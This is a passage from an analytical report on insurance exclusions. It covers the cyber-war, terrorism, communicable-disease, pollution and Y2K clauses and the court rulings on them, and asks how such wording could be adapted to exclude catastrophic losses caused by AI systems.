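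Insurers still face delays in attribution under the newer wording. In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and heated fridges and freezers to about 50°C. The attack hit about 350 stores by one count and about 700 by the finance minister's. Eight days later, no group had claimed it (Hinton, 2026, *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*). France had blamed Iran by November 9 (Snape, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge hacks as brokers confront cyber-physical exposures*).

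Four weeks is fast for a government, but a shop with spoiled stock needs money sooner. Lockton's *Cyber insurance*, a broker's note, warns that gathering evidence about attribution may delay payment even if the insurer ultimately cannot prove its case. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may pay for emergency technical help in the meantime while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

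### How much harm is enough

LMA 5567A excludes a peacetime cyber operation only if it makes a country an "impacted state". The operation must have had a "major detrimental impact" on the country's security or defense, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. The clause lists banks, health services and utilities as examples of such services.

The clause does not define how much harm counts as "major". Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) had already identified this gap in the original versions. Simmons & Simmons ask how long the disruption would have to last and whether the exclusion would still apply if a country quickly restored its defenses, questions that no court has answered.

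Some cases are easier to judge. In the summer of 2026, hackers interfered with water systems in at least seven American states, including more than 30 local systems in Minnesota. Snape (2026) reported in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance’s war exclusion debate* that several utilities switched to manual operation and that officials considered the water safe. Water supply is an essential service, but the country kept functioning, so even firm proof of Iranian involvement would probably not have been enough to trigger the exclusion. Rosanes thinks the same of attacks on individual companies, such as the thefts from universities and businesses for which American prosecutors charged 17 Iranians in August 2026.

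The threshold suits policyholders, since most state hacking does limited damage and they still want cover for it. It protects insurers less well from accumulation. Suppose Merck's policies had contained LMA 5567A when NotPetya struck, and the insurers had proved that Russia was responsible. NotPetya stopped work at banks, hospitals and government offices in Ukraine, so Ukraine might well have counted as an impacted state. But the clause has a carve-back for computers outside the impacted state, where most of Merck's were. The insurers would have had to pay for those machines, and for thousands more at other companies in dozens of countries.

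The clause's carve-back does not apply to operations in a war. Unless insurers could show that NotPetya was part of the armed conflict in eastern Ukraine, the clause would have left them liable for most of the worldwide damage, which a White House assessment put at more than $10 billion. LMA 5564A would have excluded all of the damage, but it also excludes a foreign intelligence service's theft of files from a single firm.

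### The attack on Stryker

A better test of the new clauses came in 2026. On March 11, eleven days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, hackers attacked Stryker, an American company that makes surgical equipment and hospital beds. They gained control of Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff laptops and phones, and used it to erase devices. A group called Handala claimed the attack. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, while Stryker's chief executive later spoke of 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the disruption to manufacturing, ordering and shipping had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter earnings.

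On March 19 the Justice Department announced that it had seized websites belonging to Iran's intelligence ministry, and that the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for the attack. An insurer would call this an official attribution, but a policyholder's lawyer might reply that claiming credit for an attack is not the same as carrying it out. Four days later, Araullo (2026) still wrote in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that the government had issued no formal determination. Officials also described a "malware attack", whereas Stryker (2026) had told customers that the hackers deployed no malware.

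The harm was probably not great enough for the impacted-state test. Stryker told customers that the attack did not affect its products. But according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*, prosecutors wrote that the attack had "interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care" in some Maryland hospitals, where clinicians had to describe patients' conditions over the radio. Health care is one of the clause's essential services, but disruption at some hospitals in one state falls well short of a major impact on the functioning of the United States.

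An insurer could instead rely on the part of LMA 5567A that excludes operations "carried out as part of a war", which sets no minimum for the harm. Its argument would be fairly strong because the intelligence ministry of a country at war had apparently backed the attack, the target held a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and Handala called the attack retaliation. The policyholder could answer that wiping a medical company's laptops served no military purpose. *Insurance coverage strategies for losses arising from the Middle East conflict* (2026), by Covington, the firm that represented Merck, suggests that war exclusions may depend on how closely a loss is connected to armed operations or a government's military objectives. The original 2021 text would have been better for the insurer because it only required the operation to take place "in the course of" a war.

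In *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy*, a broker's analysis from before the government's announcement, Mula expected that courts would have to decide such questions. They may not in this case, because Stryker, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026), does not appear to have had a cyber policy.

### Letting an official decide

American terrorism insurance avoids much of this argument by letting one person decide whether an event counts as terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the next year. Insurers must offer businesses cover for acts of terrorism that the government certifies, and the government shares the cost of very large losses. If a business declines the cover, its insurer can exclude certified acts. The insurer then has to show only that the government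 certified the event and that the event caused the loss.

The Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify an act after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and nobody can challenge the decision in court. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and must normally cause damage inside the United States. Whoever committed it must have been trying to coerce the public or influence the government. Property and casualty insurance losses must also exceed $5 million in total.

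The $5 million threshold, like the one for nuclear accidents, is unrelated to how much insurers can bear, since a warehouse fire can cost more. Government money is available only if the industry's losses from certified acts exceed a separate threshold of $200 million in a year.

The Treasury certified no acts in the program's first two decades. The most prominent candidate was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror, but the Treasury neither certified it nor formally declined to. Insured losses were probably below $5 million, because much of the cost was medical treatment and the Act does not count health insurance.

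The lack of a decision mattered to shops and restaurants that had closed during the investigation. A restaurant that had declined terrorism cover could have lost its claim if the event had been certified, and because of the $5 million condition, that depended partly on how much everyone else had lost. Congress responded in 2015 by telling the Treasury to adopt a timetable for its decisions.

Certification removes much of the uncertainty once it happens. One declaration applies to every policy that refers to it, so courts in different states cannot reach different answers about the same bombing, and no insurer has to investigate the attacker's motives. But it gives one politician a lot of power. A Secretary might hesitate to certify an attack because doing so would commit public money, embarrass the government or take cover away from victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also took more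 than a year to rule on Three Mile Island, but it published its measurements and reasons, so critics could dispute them.

A clause that depends on certification also works only if there is a certifier. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program expires on December 31, 2027, unless Congress renews it. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has rewritten one of its endorsements in case the program expires.

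Insurers could appoint their own certifier instead. Some London policies end automatically if war breaks out between any two of five major powers, but it is hard to tell when such a war has begun if no troops have crossed a border. The association reported in August 2026 that a working group was considering an independent panel of experts to reduce disputes. A panel would avoid some of the political pressure that a minister would face, but it would lack a government's intelligence about who had attacked whom.

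### When no one intended the harm

These triggers all require someone to have acted with a purpose, but a catastrophic AI loss may not involve any such person. Suppose an AI agent that runs equipment for several electricity companies misreads a sensor and shuts down the grid for a week. The shutdown might do more harm to the country than any cyberattack so far, but LMA 5567A would not exclude it, because no state used the agent to disrupt anything. The Treasury also could not certify it as terrorism.

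The clauses do apply when a state uses AI as a weapon, just as they would if it attacked without AI. An insurer can exclude the loss if a foreign intelligence service uses a model to write malware that closes hospitals across a country, but it has to pay if a criminal gang uses the same model to do the same damage.

A drafter might try to solve this by replacing "a state" with "an AI system", so that the exclusion applied to operations by, at the direction of or under the control of an AI system. Those words suit a government, because ministries give orders to officers and contractors, but they are hard to apply to an attack that a human and an AI carry out together. Suppose a criminal chooses the target, a model writes the code, and an AI agent decides when to release it and which machines to infect. The human directed the operation and the agent controlled much of it, so the insurer and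 the policyholder would each have a reasonable case about whether the exclusion applies.

The evidence would also be harder to get than in the Stryker case. Intelligence agencies have long experience tracing attacks to foreign states, and Handala wanted the credit. An AI system's contribution may appear only in the records of the person who used it. If the criminal downloaded the model and ran it on a private machine, the developer has no log of its use. Investigators cannot reliably tell from malware whether a person or a model wrote it.

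The harm threshold in LMA 5567A is more useful because it would work without a hostile actor. An exclusion could apply whenever an AI system's conduct caused major harm to a country's essential services, regardless of intent. That would exclude both the week without electricity and the gang's attack on hospitals. A claims handler could also apply it without knowing what other insurers owed, because the power outage would be public knowledge.

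The threshold would still miss some of the losses insurers fear most. If a faulty foundation model stopped work at 50,000 firms spread across sixty countries, every one of those countries might keep functioning. NotPetya cost billions worldwide but did major harm to perhaps one state.

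## Contagion: a trigger that a laboratory can confirm

An epidemic has no site boundary and can occur without a hostile government, so the triggers that work for radiation and war are of little use for excluding it. But a laboratory can identify the pathogen from a swab, usually within a day or two, regardless of who spread it or why. Insurers based an exclusion on this well before COVID-19.

### A pathogen, or the fear of one

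The standard American wording dates from July 2006, when the Insurance Services Office filed a one-page endorsement, CP 01 40, for commercial property policies. It excludes loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that makes or can make people ill. Podoshen (2006), in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*, gave two reasons for the filing. Insurers feared that a pandemic would bring claims their policies were not meant to cover, and some courts were reading the older pollution exclusion narrowly, so a general reference to contamination might not protect them.

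The definition depends on what an organism can do to people. The live bacteria a yogurt maker uses don't cause disease, so the exclusion would not apply if a faulty heater let them ruin a batch. Listeria in the same factory's milk is one of the circular's examples of what the exclusion removes from coverage.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Communicable Disease Endorsement* (2020), known as LMA 5393, is dated March 25, two weeks after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. It defines a communicable disease as any disease that an agent can carry from one organism to another, if the disease or agent can harm or threaten people's health or welfare, or the value or use of insured property. The agent may be a virus, a bacterium, a parasite or a variation of one, "whether deemed living or not", so a court need not decide whether viruses are alive.

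CP 01 40 and LMA 5393 differ more in how they link a loss to a disease than in their definitions. LMA 5393 excludes loss arising directly or indirectly from a disease, and also loss "occurring concurrently or in any sequence with" one. It then adds "the fear or threat (whether actual or perceived)" of a disease. Suppose a hotel closes for a week because newspapers report a suspected case of plague among its guests, and the test comes back negative. CP 01 40 would not apply, because no bacterium caused the loss. LMA 5393 would apply, because the guests perceived a threat. The insurer would need only evidence that people were afraid, not a laboratory result.

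The hotel would often have no claim anyway, because property policies usually pay for lost income only after physical damage. The words about fear matter most in policies that also cover closures without damage.

Neither form has a carve-back, a sentence restoring cover for physical damage from a covered peril such as fire. The American form doesn't need one, because if a hotel burns down while an outbreak keeps it shut, fire caused the damage and the insurer pays. Under LMA 5393, the insurer could argue that the fire occurred "concurrently" with the disease, and the clause's last paragraph applies the exclusion even to exceptions elsewhere in the policy. A court would probably resist such a harsh reading, but a carve-back for fire would have prevented the argument.

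### How American courts dealt with COVID-19

McKnight's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Claims Four Years Later* reports that policyholders had filed 2,393 lawsuits over COVID-19 losses by late 2024. The figure comes from the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker, a University of Pennsylvania database led by the insurance law scholar Tom Baker. Most of the plaintiffs wanted income they had lost when they closed or cut back. Their policies typically covered lost income only if it resulted from "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. Many insurers could argue either that nothing physical had happened or that the virus exclusion applied.

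Insurers usually raised both in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a case before anyone gathers evidence. *U.S. Covid 19 Insurance Litigation and the Future of Business Income Protection* (Baker, 2021) counts the results up to March 2021. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Policy and court | Dismissed | Allowed to continue | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus exclusion, federal court | 125 | 5 | 96% |
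| Virus exclusion, state court | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| No virus exclusion, federal court | 56 | 10 | 85% |
| No virus exclusion, state court | 7 | 15 | 32% |

The exclusion clearly helped, especially in state courts, where it went with nearly double the share of dismissals. But federal judges threw out 85% of the cases in which the insurer had no virus exclusion to rely on. Those insurers won mostly because the judges found no physical loss. (A policyholder whose case continued had not won it, only survived to the next stage.)

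At first the virus exclusion looked decisive. In mid-October 2020, according to the tracker's posts collected in *Virus exclusions* (Baker, 2021), policyholders were ahead by 8 to 4 where the policy contained no virus exclusion and behind by 16 to 3 where it did. Judges then settled on a strict reading of physical loss. *Reinfection* (Shugrue, Stempel and colleagues, 2021), an early study of 484 rulings on the merits up to July 2021, reports that insurers had won 86.2% of them. In about 60% of the cases the court required something like a permanent structural change to the property, and insurers won essentially every case in which the court expressly said so. The coding was incomplete, but the appeals went the same way. By June 2022 all 11 regional federal appeals courts had ruled for insurers on physical loss, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and the US Supreme Court declined to take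 up the question.

A few state courts disagreed. The National Law Review reported that North Carolina's highest court ruled for policyholders in one of the last big cases, which involved a policy without a virus exclusion.

The two defenses also reinforced each other, which makes it hard to isolate the exclusion's own effect. To show physical loss, a restaurant would want to plead that the virus was on its tables and in its air. If its policy had a virus exclusion, that claim would also trigger the exclusion. Shugrue and colleagues describe a Michigan restaurant group that instead said the virus had never been at its premises and blamed only the state's closure order. It lost because an order does not physically damage a restaurant.

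Where the exclusion did decide a case, its exact words mattered. A New Hampshire hotel group had policies from several insurers, most of which excluded "microorganisms" without mentioning viruses in the definition. One insurer, Axis, had used the word "virus". Baker reports that the trial court ruled for the hotels against every insurer except Axis. In 2023 the state's highest court reversed the hotels' victory, again because it found no physical loss. A federal judge in Florida also found an unusual virus exclusion written by The Hartford ambiguous. The insurers in these cases had trouble because a drafter had chosen a slightly wrong noun or placed the right one awkwardly, even though everyone agreed about the biology.

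### The virus, the order and the empty restaurant

A positive test shows that a pathogen is present. A test can also show where an infection came from, if the strain in a guest's lungs matches the one in a hotel's water tank, but it can't show why a business lost money. In the spring of 2020, a typical restaurant was restricted by a governor's order, its customers would have stayed at home anyway, and perhaps no infected person had ever eaten there.

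Policyholders argued that the exclusion didn't apply because the order, not the virus, had caused their losses. In Shugrue and colleagues' preliminary coding, this argument succeeded in fewer than 5% of the decisions where the coders could tell. Courts usually answered that the virus was the "efficient proximate cause", meaning the one that set the others in motion, because it had led governments to issue the orders. Crowell's *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad* (2021) summarized one such ruling. Minor league baseball teams blamed their lost seasons on the virus, government restrictions and the major league's failure to supply players. The law firm Gfeller Laurie reports that the court enforced the exclusion under the laws of ten states, because the teams' own complaint had named the virus as the cause. The court rejected the argument about the players under another exclusion, for suspended contracts.

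The courts could decide these cases without testing the premises for the virus, because the pandemic was common knowledge and it was easy to see that the virus had led to the orders that closed the businesses. Losses from customers' fear were harder to connect to the property. In a hotel's case, a judge thought people's decisions to stay away were too remote from the building to count as "direct" physical loss. That ruling concerned the grant of cover, so it left open whether fear alone would have satisfied an exclusion like CP 01 40. The question does not arise under LMA 5393, which names fear as a trigger.

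### One case of illness among thousands

In Britain the argument about causes ran in the opposite direction, because policyholders needed disease to be the cause of their losses. Many small businesses had policies that covered interruption following a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) within a set distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, brought a test case for policyholders against eight insurers, and the UK Supreme Court ruled on it in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

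The judges agreed with the insurers that such clauses covered only the effects of cases inside the circle. The insurers then argued that the local cases had not caused the closures under the ordinary "but for" test, because the closures would have happened without them. The government had closed businesses because of the national outbreak, and would almost certainly have closed those in any one 25-mile circle even if that circle had been free of COVID-19. But about 20 such circles would cover England, and the same reasoning applies to each. It implies that none of the cases caused the closures, even though the disease did.

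The Court illustrated the problem with 20 people who together push a bus over a cliff, when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The bus would still have fallen if any one of them had not pushed. Whenever fewer contributions would have been enough, no single one passes the but-for test, even if together they obviously did the damage. The Court concluded that each case of illness was a separate and equally effective cause of the government's measures. A business had to show only that the measures responded to cases that included at least one inside its circle.

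One insurer, QBE, proposed as a compromise that a court compare the cases inside the circle with all those outside, and that the insurer pay only if the two groups had roughly similar effect. The Court rejected this as unworkable. Somebody would have to find out where every patient had been, then decide whether the local share had to reach 40%, 30% or some other figure, with no guidance from the policy. The Court did not object to arbitrary lines that people can apply, such as a 25-mile radius or a speed limit.

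The judgment is about a grant of cover, and its reasoning is harsher on policyholders when an insurer applies it to an exclusion. The Court restated the general English rule that if an insured cause and an excluded cause together produce a loss, the exclusion usually prevails. If each tiny contribution also counts as a full cause, a single excluded contribution among thousands might defeat an entire claim. The Court did not decide this. It said repeatedly that the answer depends on what the parties agreed to, and it refused to count an infected passenger on a train passing through the circle, which suggests that judges would look for ways to ignore the most trivial contributions.

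AI losses could easily take this form. Suppose that on a hot evening the price of electricity drops and half a million home thermostats switch on the air conditioning within the same minute. AI agents control some of them and simple timers control the rest. The grid fails, and a butcher whose policy excludes spoilage "caused by an AI system" loses a cold room full of meat. If a court asks whether the blackout would have happened without any particular agent, the answer is always yes, so the exclusion never applies. If it treats every thermostat as an equal cause, the exclusion applies even if agents ran only one in a hundred. It would be sensible to ask how much of the surge the agents caused together, but that is very close to the weighing that the Court found unworkable.

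The definition of a catastrophic AI loss uses the phrase "materially contributes" but gives no figure. A clause could avoid part of the difficulty by stating one, for instance that AI systems must have contributed at least half of the surge. The butcher's insurer would then know what it had to prove, though it would still need records from half a million homes.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

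Disease resembles AI more closely than radiation or war does. Disease has no fixed site and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It spreads through the connections that businesses rely on, so one outbreak can produce claims from thousands of policyholders who have never dealt with each other, much as a single faulty model might. It also changes over time. LMA 5393 addresses this with the words "any variation thereof", and a laboratory can confirm that a mutated virus is a variation of the original because it still carries most of its ancestor's genome.

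AI differs from contagion in what a positive result means. If inspectors find legionella in a hotel's pipes, something has gone wrong, but an AI model in the hotel's booking system is part of normal business. A drafter also can't borrow the words "capable of inducing" from CP 01 40. Those words separate listeria from yogurt cultures because the two are different organisms, whereas the harmless AI model and the catastrophic one may be identical.

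The virus exclusion has succeeded in court, but it is also crude. It removes cover for a pandemic, which no private insurer could pay for, along with losses that almost any insurer could pay for, such as one dairy's spoiled milk. Insurers can accept this because most of their customers will never claim for a loss caused by a germ. An AI exclusion drafted as broadly would remove cover that customers expect to use every year.

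The reference to fear in LMA 5393 may be the more useful part to borrow. An exclusion for loss "caused by" an AI failure might miss the losses of thousands of firms that switch off a sound model after a warning from its developer. Those losses accumulate because the firms all react to the same warning on the same day. Wording modeled on LMA 5393 would exclude them, but it would also exclude the claim of a single firm that panicked over a rumor, unless the drafter required a public warning from the developer or a regulator.

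Insurers could not count on the defense that helped them most in the American cases either, which was that the virus had done nothing physical to the property. A model outage also leaves a building intact, so a property insurer could use that defense again. But cyber and professional liability policies commonly pay for losses without physical damage, so an AI exclusion in one of those would have to succeed on its own wording.

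## Pollution: how courts narrowed an exclusion written too broadly

The pollution exclusion is standard in American general liability policies, and judges have argued about it for half a century. Some courts read it too narrowly for insurers to rely on it against disease. It is a closer model for a broad AI exclusion than the nuclear, war or disease clauses, because chemicals, like software, are part of nearly every business. It is also the best evidence of how courts treat an exclusion whose definition covers much of daily life.

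### From "sudden and accidental" to "absolute"

Before 1966 the standard liability policy covered harm from an "accident", and courts often counted pollution as one. Insurers then replaced "accident" with a defined term, "occurrence", but courts still made them pay for pollution that had built up over years. In 1970 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, and insurers expected more claims. That year they added an endorsement that excluded harm from the release of irritants, contaminants or pollutants into land, air or water, unless the release was "sudden and accidental".

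If "sudden" meant abrupt, the policy would cover a burst tank but not a slow leak. Policyholders argued that the word could also mean unexpected, and many courts agreed. Under that reading, a company whose factory had leaked solvent for ten years without its knowledge might collect. In 1980, Congress widened companies' liability for cleaning up hazardous waste.

Insurers responded in 1985 with the absolute pollution exclusion. It dropped the carve-back and the requirement that the pollutant reach land, air or water. It defined pollutants as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant", with examples such as smoke, fumes, acids, chemicals and waste.

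Unlike the nuclear form, which specifies 25 grams of plutonium, this definition contains no quantity. The drafters had to correct it almost immediately. Cozen O'Connor's *What Is a Pollutant* describes an endorsement to the 1986 edition that added an exception for "hostile" fires, meaning fires that burn out of control. Without that exception, an insurer could have treated smoke from a burning building as pollution.

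### Drain cleaner, a furnace and a wasp spray

The best-known warning about the definition came in a case where the judges enforced it. A benefits fund in St. Louis had sold an old electrical transformer to a scrap dealer. A worker cut it open with a blowtorch, spilling about 80 gallons of oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Flaum (1992) wrote for the federal Seventh Circuit in *Pipefitters Welfare Educational Fund v. Westchester Fire Insurance Company* that this was plainly pollution.

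But Judge Flaum called the terms "irritant" and "contaminant" "virtually boundless" when read in isolation. Read that way, the exclusion would bar coverage for someone who slipped on spilled Drano, a drain cleaner, or had an allergic reaction to chlorine in a public pool. Other courts had already refused to apply the exclusion to injuries from what Flaum called "everyday activities gone slightly, but not surprisingly, awry", such as exposure to peeling lead paint. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether to adopt the same limit, because the PCB spill would have been excluded either way.

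The Illinois Supreme Court did adopt a limit five years later. A furnace in a commercial building had given off carbon monoxide, and six employees of a tenant sued the owners. The insurer had a strong textual argument, since carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that federal rules list as an air pollutant. McMorrow (1997), in *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms*, accepted that the wording looked specific but held that it applied only to "traditional environmental pollution", because insurers had written the exclusion to avoid the cost of environmental lawsuits and words such as "discharge" and "dispersal" came from environmental law. A dissenting judge said the ruling's only principle was "that words have no meaning" and accused the majority of rewriting the contract.

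The next important case was *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003). A tenant in California asked her landlord to get rid of wasps, and a pest control company sprayed the building. She died within days, and her parents sued the landlord, blaming the pesticide. His insurer paid for his defense, then stopped, citing the pollution exclusion. The California Supreme Court ruled for the landlord. Under California law an exclusion must be "conspicuous, plain and clear", and the judges doubted that an ordinary reader would think of spraying for wasps as pollution.

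The judges checked this against a database of news articles. They found 246 results that used "discharge" as a verb in the same sentence as "pesticide". Only two described the normal use of a pesticide, and both discussed insurance or law. The judges also found no evidence that insurers had told customers about such a large cut in cover, or had lowered premiums to match.

The California Supreme Court admitted that terms such as "environmental pollution" are "not paragons of precision". IRMI's *Ordinary Negligence Involving Toxic Chemicals Not Pollution* warned insurers in the state that they could no longer quickly deny claims involving toxic chemicals. They would have to investigate whether each claim involved an ordinary careless act or widespread pollution, a distinction that is not in the 1985 wording.

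### The literal reading in Florida

Other courts apply the definition as written. In 1998 the Florida Supreme Court decided two cases together under the name *Deni Associates*. In one, ammonia spilled from a blueprint machine during a move inside an office building, and people inhaled the fumes. In the other, the owners of a citrus grove faced claims after insecticide from aerial spraying hit bystanders. The court found the exclusion clear and applied it to both. It refused to consider the drafting history and rejected the idea that a policyholder's reasonable expectations should affect the result.

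The federal Eleventh Circuit later repeated the Florida court's warning that judges should not "place limitations upon the plain language of a policy exclusion". There is a good case for this approach, because both sides can read the policy before they sign it, and a judge who later narrows an exclusion gives the customer cover that nobody priced. A business that wants pollution cover may be able to buy it separately. The Florida Senate noted in a summary of the case that insurers can offer limited pollution cover for an extra premium.

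Yet the Florida judges also said that courts would not read a policy to reach an absurd result, but did not explain how to recognize one. California's judges called that combination "a recipe for judicial confusion". In 2023 a Florida appeal court had to decide whether blood is a pollutant, after an intruder bled in a family's home. The court called the exclusion "plain and unambiguous" (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2023). It still had to compare blood with the exclusion's listed examples, and according to WUFT (2023) it ruled against the insurer because blood is "materially different" from them.

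### The same loss in different states

In their 2003 survey of other states' highest courts, the California judges listed ten that had read the exclusion narrowly and five that had read it broadly, with Pennsylvania in both groups. The table compares outcomes for similar losses. It draws on that survey, a summary of the carbon monoxide cases in Law360's *Alaska Justices Asked For Pollution Exclusion Input* (2023), and the Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *The Estate of Josiah Wheeler v. Garrison Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (Borghesan, 2025).

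| Loss | Exclusion did not apply | Exclusion applied |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide inside a building | Alaska, Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio | Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota |
| Lead paint that someone swallowed | Maryland, Pennsylvania | Wisconsin |
| Pesticide sprayed near people | California | Florida |
| Gasoline leaking from a filling station | Indiana | Alaska |

The policies were not identical, but they defined a pollutant in nearly the same way. Courts can disagree even about a single incident. Taft's *A Tale of Two Courts and Ambiguity in the Pollution Exclusion* describes a bar, the Hog's Breath Saloon, whose staff poured greasy water down a sewer drain. A city employee cleaning the sewer encountered hydrogen sulfide, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the bar's insurance coverage.

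### Three rulings since 2024

Courts have continued to disagree. In Alaska, a seventeen-year-old died of carbon monoxide poisoning in the bathtub of a rented cabin because the water heater's exhaust pipe did not lead outside. The owners accepted liability for $1.4 million to his estate and $140,000 to each parent. A federal judge ruled for their insurer in 2022, but the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2025.

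Borghesan conceded that the insurer's literal reading was reasonable, but it would also exclude injuries from bear repellent or scalding shower water, and the rest of the policy supported a narrower reading. The next two exclusions dealt with lead and asbestos. Because the insurer had listed those separately, a homeowner could infer that the pollution exclusion did not apply to toxic substances found around the house. The Illinois court had relied heavily on the exclusion's history, but the Alaska court thought that history irrelevant because most policyholders do not know it. Courts that narrow the exclusion may therefore agree on the outcome for different reasons, which makes the next case harder to predict.

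The Hawai‘i Supreme Court's *Aloha Petroleum, LTD. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (2024) shows that a narrow reading can still favor insurers. Two local governments had sued Aloha, a fuel seller, and several oil companies over damage from climate change. The court limited the exclusion to traditional pollution. It defined this as the release of a damaging substance into the environment, where its presence causes harm, and held that greenhouse gases met that definition.

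A Wisconsin court had earlier held that carbon dioxide from people's breath in a poorly ventilated office was not a pollutant. The Hawai‘i Supreme Court saw no contradiction in treating carbon dioxide emitted into the atmosphere as a pollutant, because billions of tons there do harm that the amount in one office does not. It refused to classify the gas "on a molecule-by-molecule basis". This precedent is helpful for AI because a harmless model and a catastrophic one may also be identical.

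Illinois lawyers were still arguing in 2026 about what counted as "traditional" pollution, the limit the state's highest court had adopted in 1997. People living near a plant that sterilized medical equipment said its ethylene oxide emissions had made them ill over more than 35 years. The plant's owners had a state permit and argued that permitted emissions were not traditional pollution. Two Illinois appellate decisions supported them, and the Seventh Circuit asked the state's highest court for help because the "exact scope of traditional environmental pollution remains unclear". In *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company* (Cunningham, 2026), the court answered that permits are irrelevant. The owners would not have needed a permit if the emissions had not been pollution. The court also overruled both appellate decisions insofar as they conflicted with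 its answer.

### Exclusions that leave too little cover

Courts also object when an exclusion takes back nearly everything the policy grants. Lawyers call such cover illusory, because the customer pays for protection that could hardly ever pay out. Indiana's highest court used this reasoning in 1996, in the filling station case in the table. It said that no one could read the pollution exclusion literally, because doing so would "negate virtually all coverage". The California judges similarly said that a literal reading would remove cover for almost every injury from a harmful substance. A court that accepts the objection may read the exclusion more narrowly or decline to enforce it.

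The doctrine protects policyholders less than its name suggests, because an exclusion can remove a company's largest risk as long as it leaves some real cover in place. Aloha argued that product liability cover was worthless to a gasoline seller if it excluded the effects of burning gasoline. The Hawai‘i Supreme Court replied that the policy would still pay if bad fuel destroyed a customer's engine.

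A restaurant could hardly use the doctrine against an exclusion for injuries "arising out of" AI, because its policy would still cover a customer's fall on the stairs. A firm that sells AI scheduling software would have a much stronger argument against the same wording in its professional liability policy. Nearly every mistake its clients might sue over would involve the software, so the firm would have paid premiums for almost no coverage. Other businesses will be able to make the same argument as they give more of their work to AI.

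### What a judge could do with a broad AI exclusion

Insurers can fairly reply that the pollution exclusion has served its main purpose. Courts in some states enforce it as written, and even under the narrower reading, the policyholders in the Hawai‘i and Illinois cases were left without coverage for the kind of large, long-lasting harm that first worried insurers. On this view, insurers can accept a few furnace and pesticide claims in exchange for simple wording. Insurers have already filed an AI exclusion that is also called "absolute".

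The pollution exclusion still worked in the states that limited it because "pollution" has an ordinary meaning. Judges who rejected the literal definition could fall back on what most people picture, such as chemical spills and factory smoke, which happened to be close to what insurers could not afford to cover. The ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence" is not close to the catastrophes insurers would want to exclude, because most people would probably think first of a chatbot, and very few chatbot errors are catastrophes.

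A judge who found an AI exclusion too broad would have little guidance in choosing a limit. One court might confine it to systems that act without human approval, which would exclude an agent's mistaken hotel booking. Another might confine it to systems that generate text or images, so the insurer would have to pay when an AI controller shut down a power grid. Neither limit depends much on whether insurers can bear the loss. In states where courts narrow broad exclusions, an insurer that used broad wording could not be certain what it had excluded, and the exclusion could end up covering the wrong losses.

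The insurer would also pay much of the cost of litigating what the exclusion means. Liability policies usually require it to fund the defense of any lawsuit that might be covered, even if it turns out later to owe nothing more. In Hawai‘i, the insurer must also provide a defense when courts around the country disagree on a point that decides coverage and the state's own courts have not ruled on it. Aloha could not use this rule because it would have lost under either reading of the exclusion. A new AI exclusion could easily produce a disagreement that does decide coverage, and years might pass before a Hawai‘i court settled it.

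A drafter can reduce the risk by writing the limit into the exclusion and naming what it must exclude. In the Ohio case *Andersen v. Highland House Co*, Resnick (2001) held that carbon monoxide from a home heater was not a pollutant "unless specifically enumerated as such", so an insurer there could have excluded it by name. Naming also carries a risk, as the lead and asbestos exclusions showed in Alaska. If an insurer puts a separate exclusion for deepfake fraud next to a general AI exclusion, a policyholder may argue that the general one does not apply to fraud.

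## Cyber exclusions: the attempt to exclude software losses

Insurers have been trying to exclude some software failures since the late 1990s. The early clauses excluded a single defect. Later ones excluded losses caused by someone using a computer to do harm, and then losses from errors involving a computer. The newest clauses base the exclusion on how many customers an event affects, or list shared services whose failure is not covered.

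### A defect with a date

Many older programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Insurers knew what would go wrong and roughly when, but not which machines would fail. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (1997) was an endorsement for American liability policies. It removed cover for injury or damage from a product or completed work if a computer, a chip or anything relying on one could not recognize "the year 2000 and beyond". It also excluded bad advice and faulty repairs by people trying to fix the problem.

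A claims handler had to show that the equipment had mishandled a date. The *Electronic Date Recognition Endorsement*, another wording of the period, nearly specifies the test. It excludes a machine's failure to work as it would have if the date had been before January 1, 1999. An engineer can often check that by setting the clock back. If an elevator controller still jams when its clock reads 1998, the fault has another cause and the insurer pays. Ordinary software failures therefore stayed covered.

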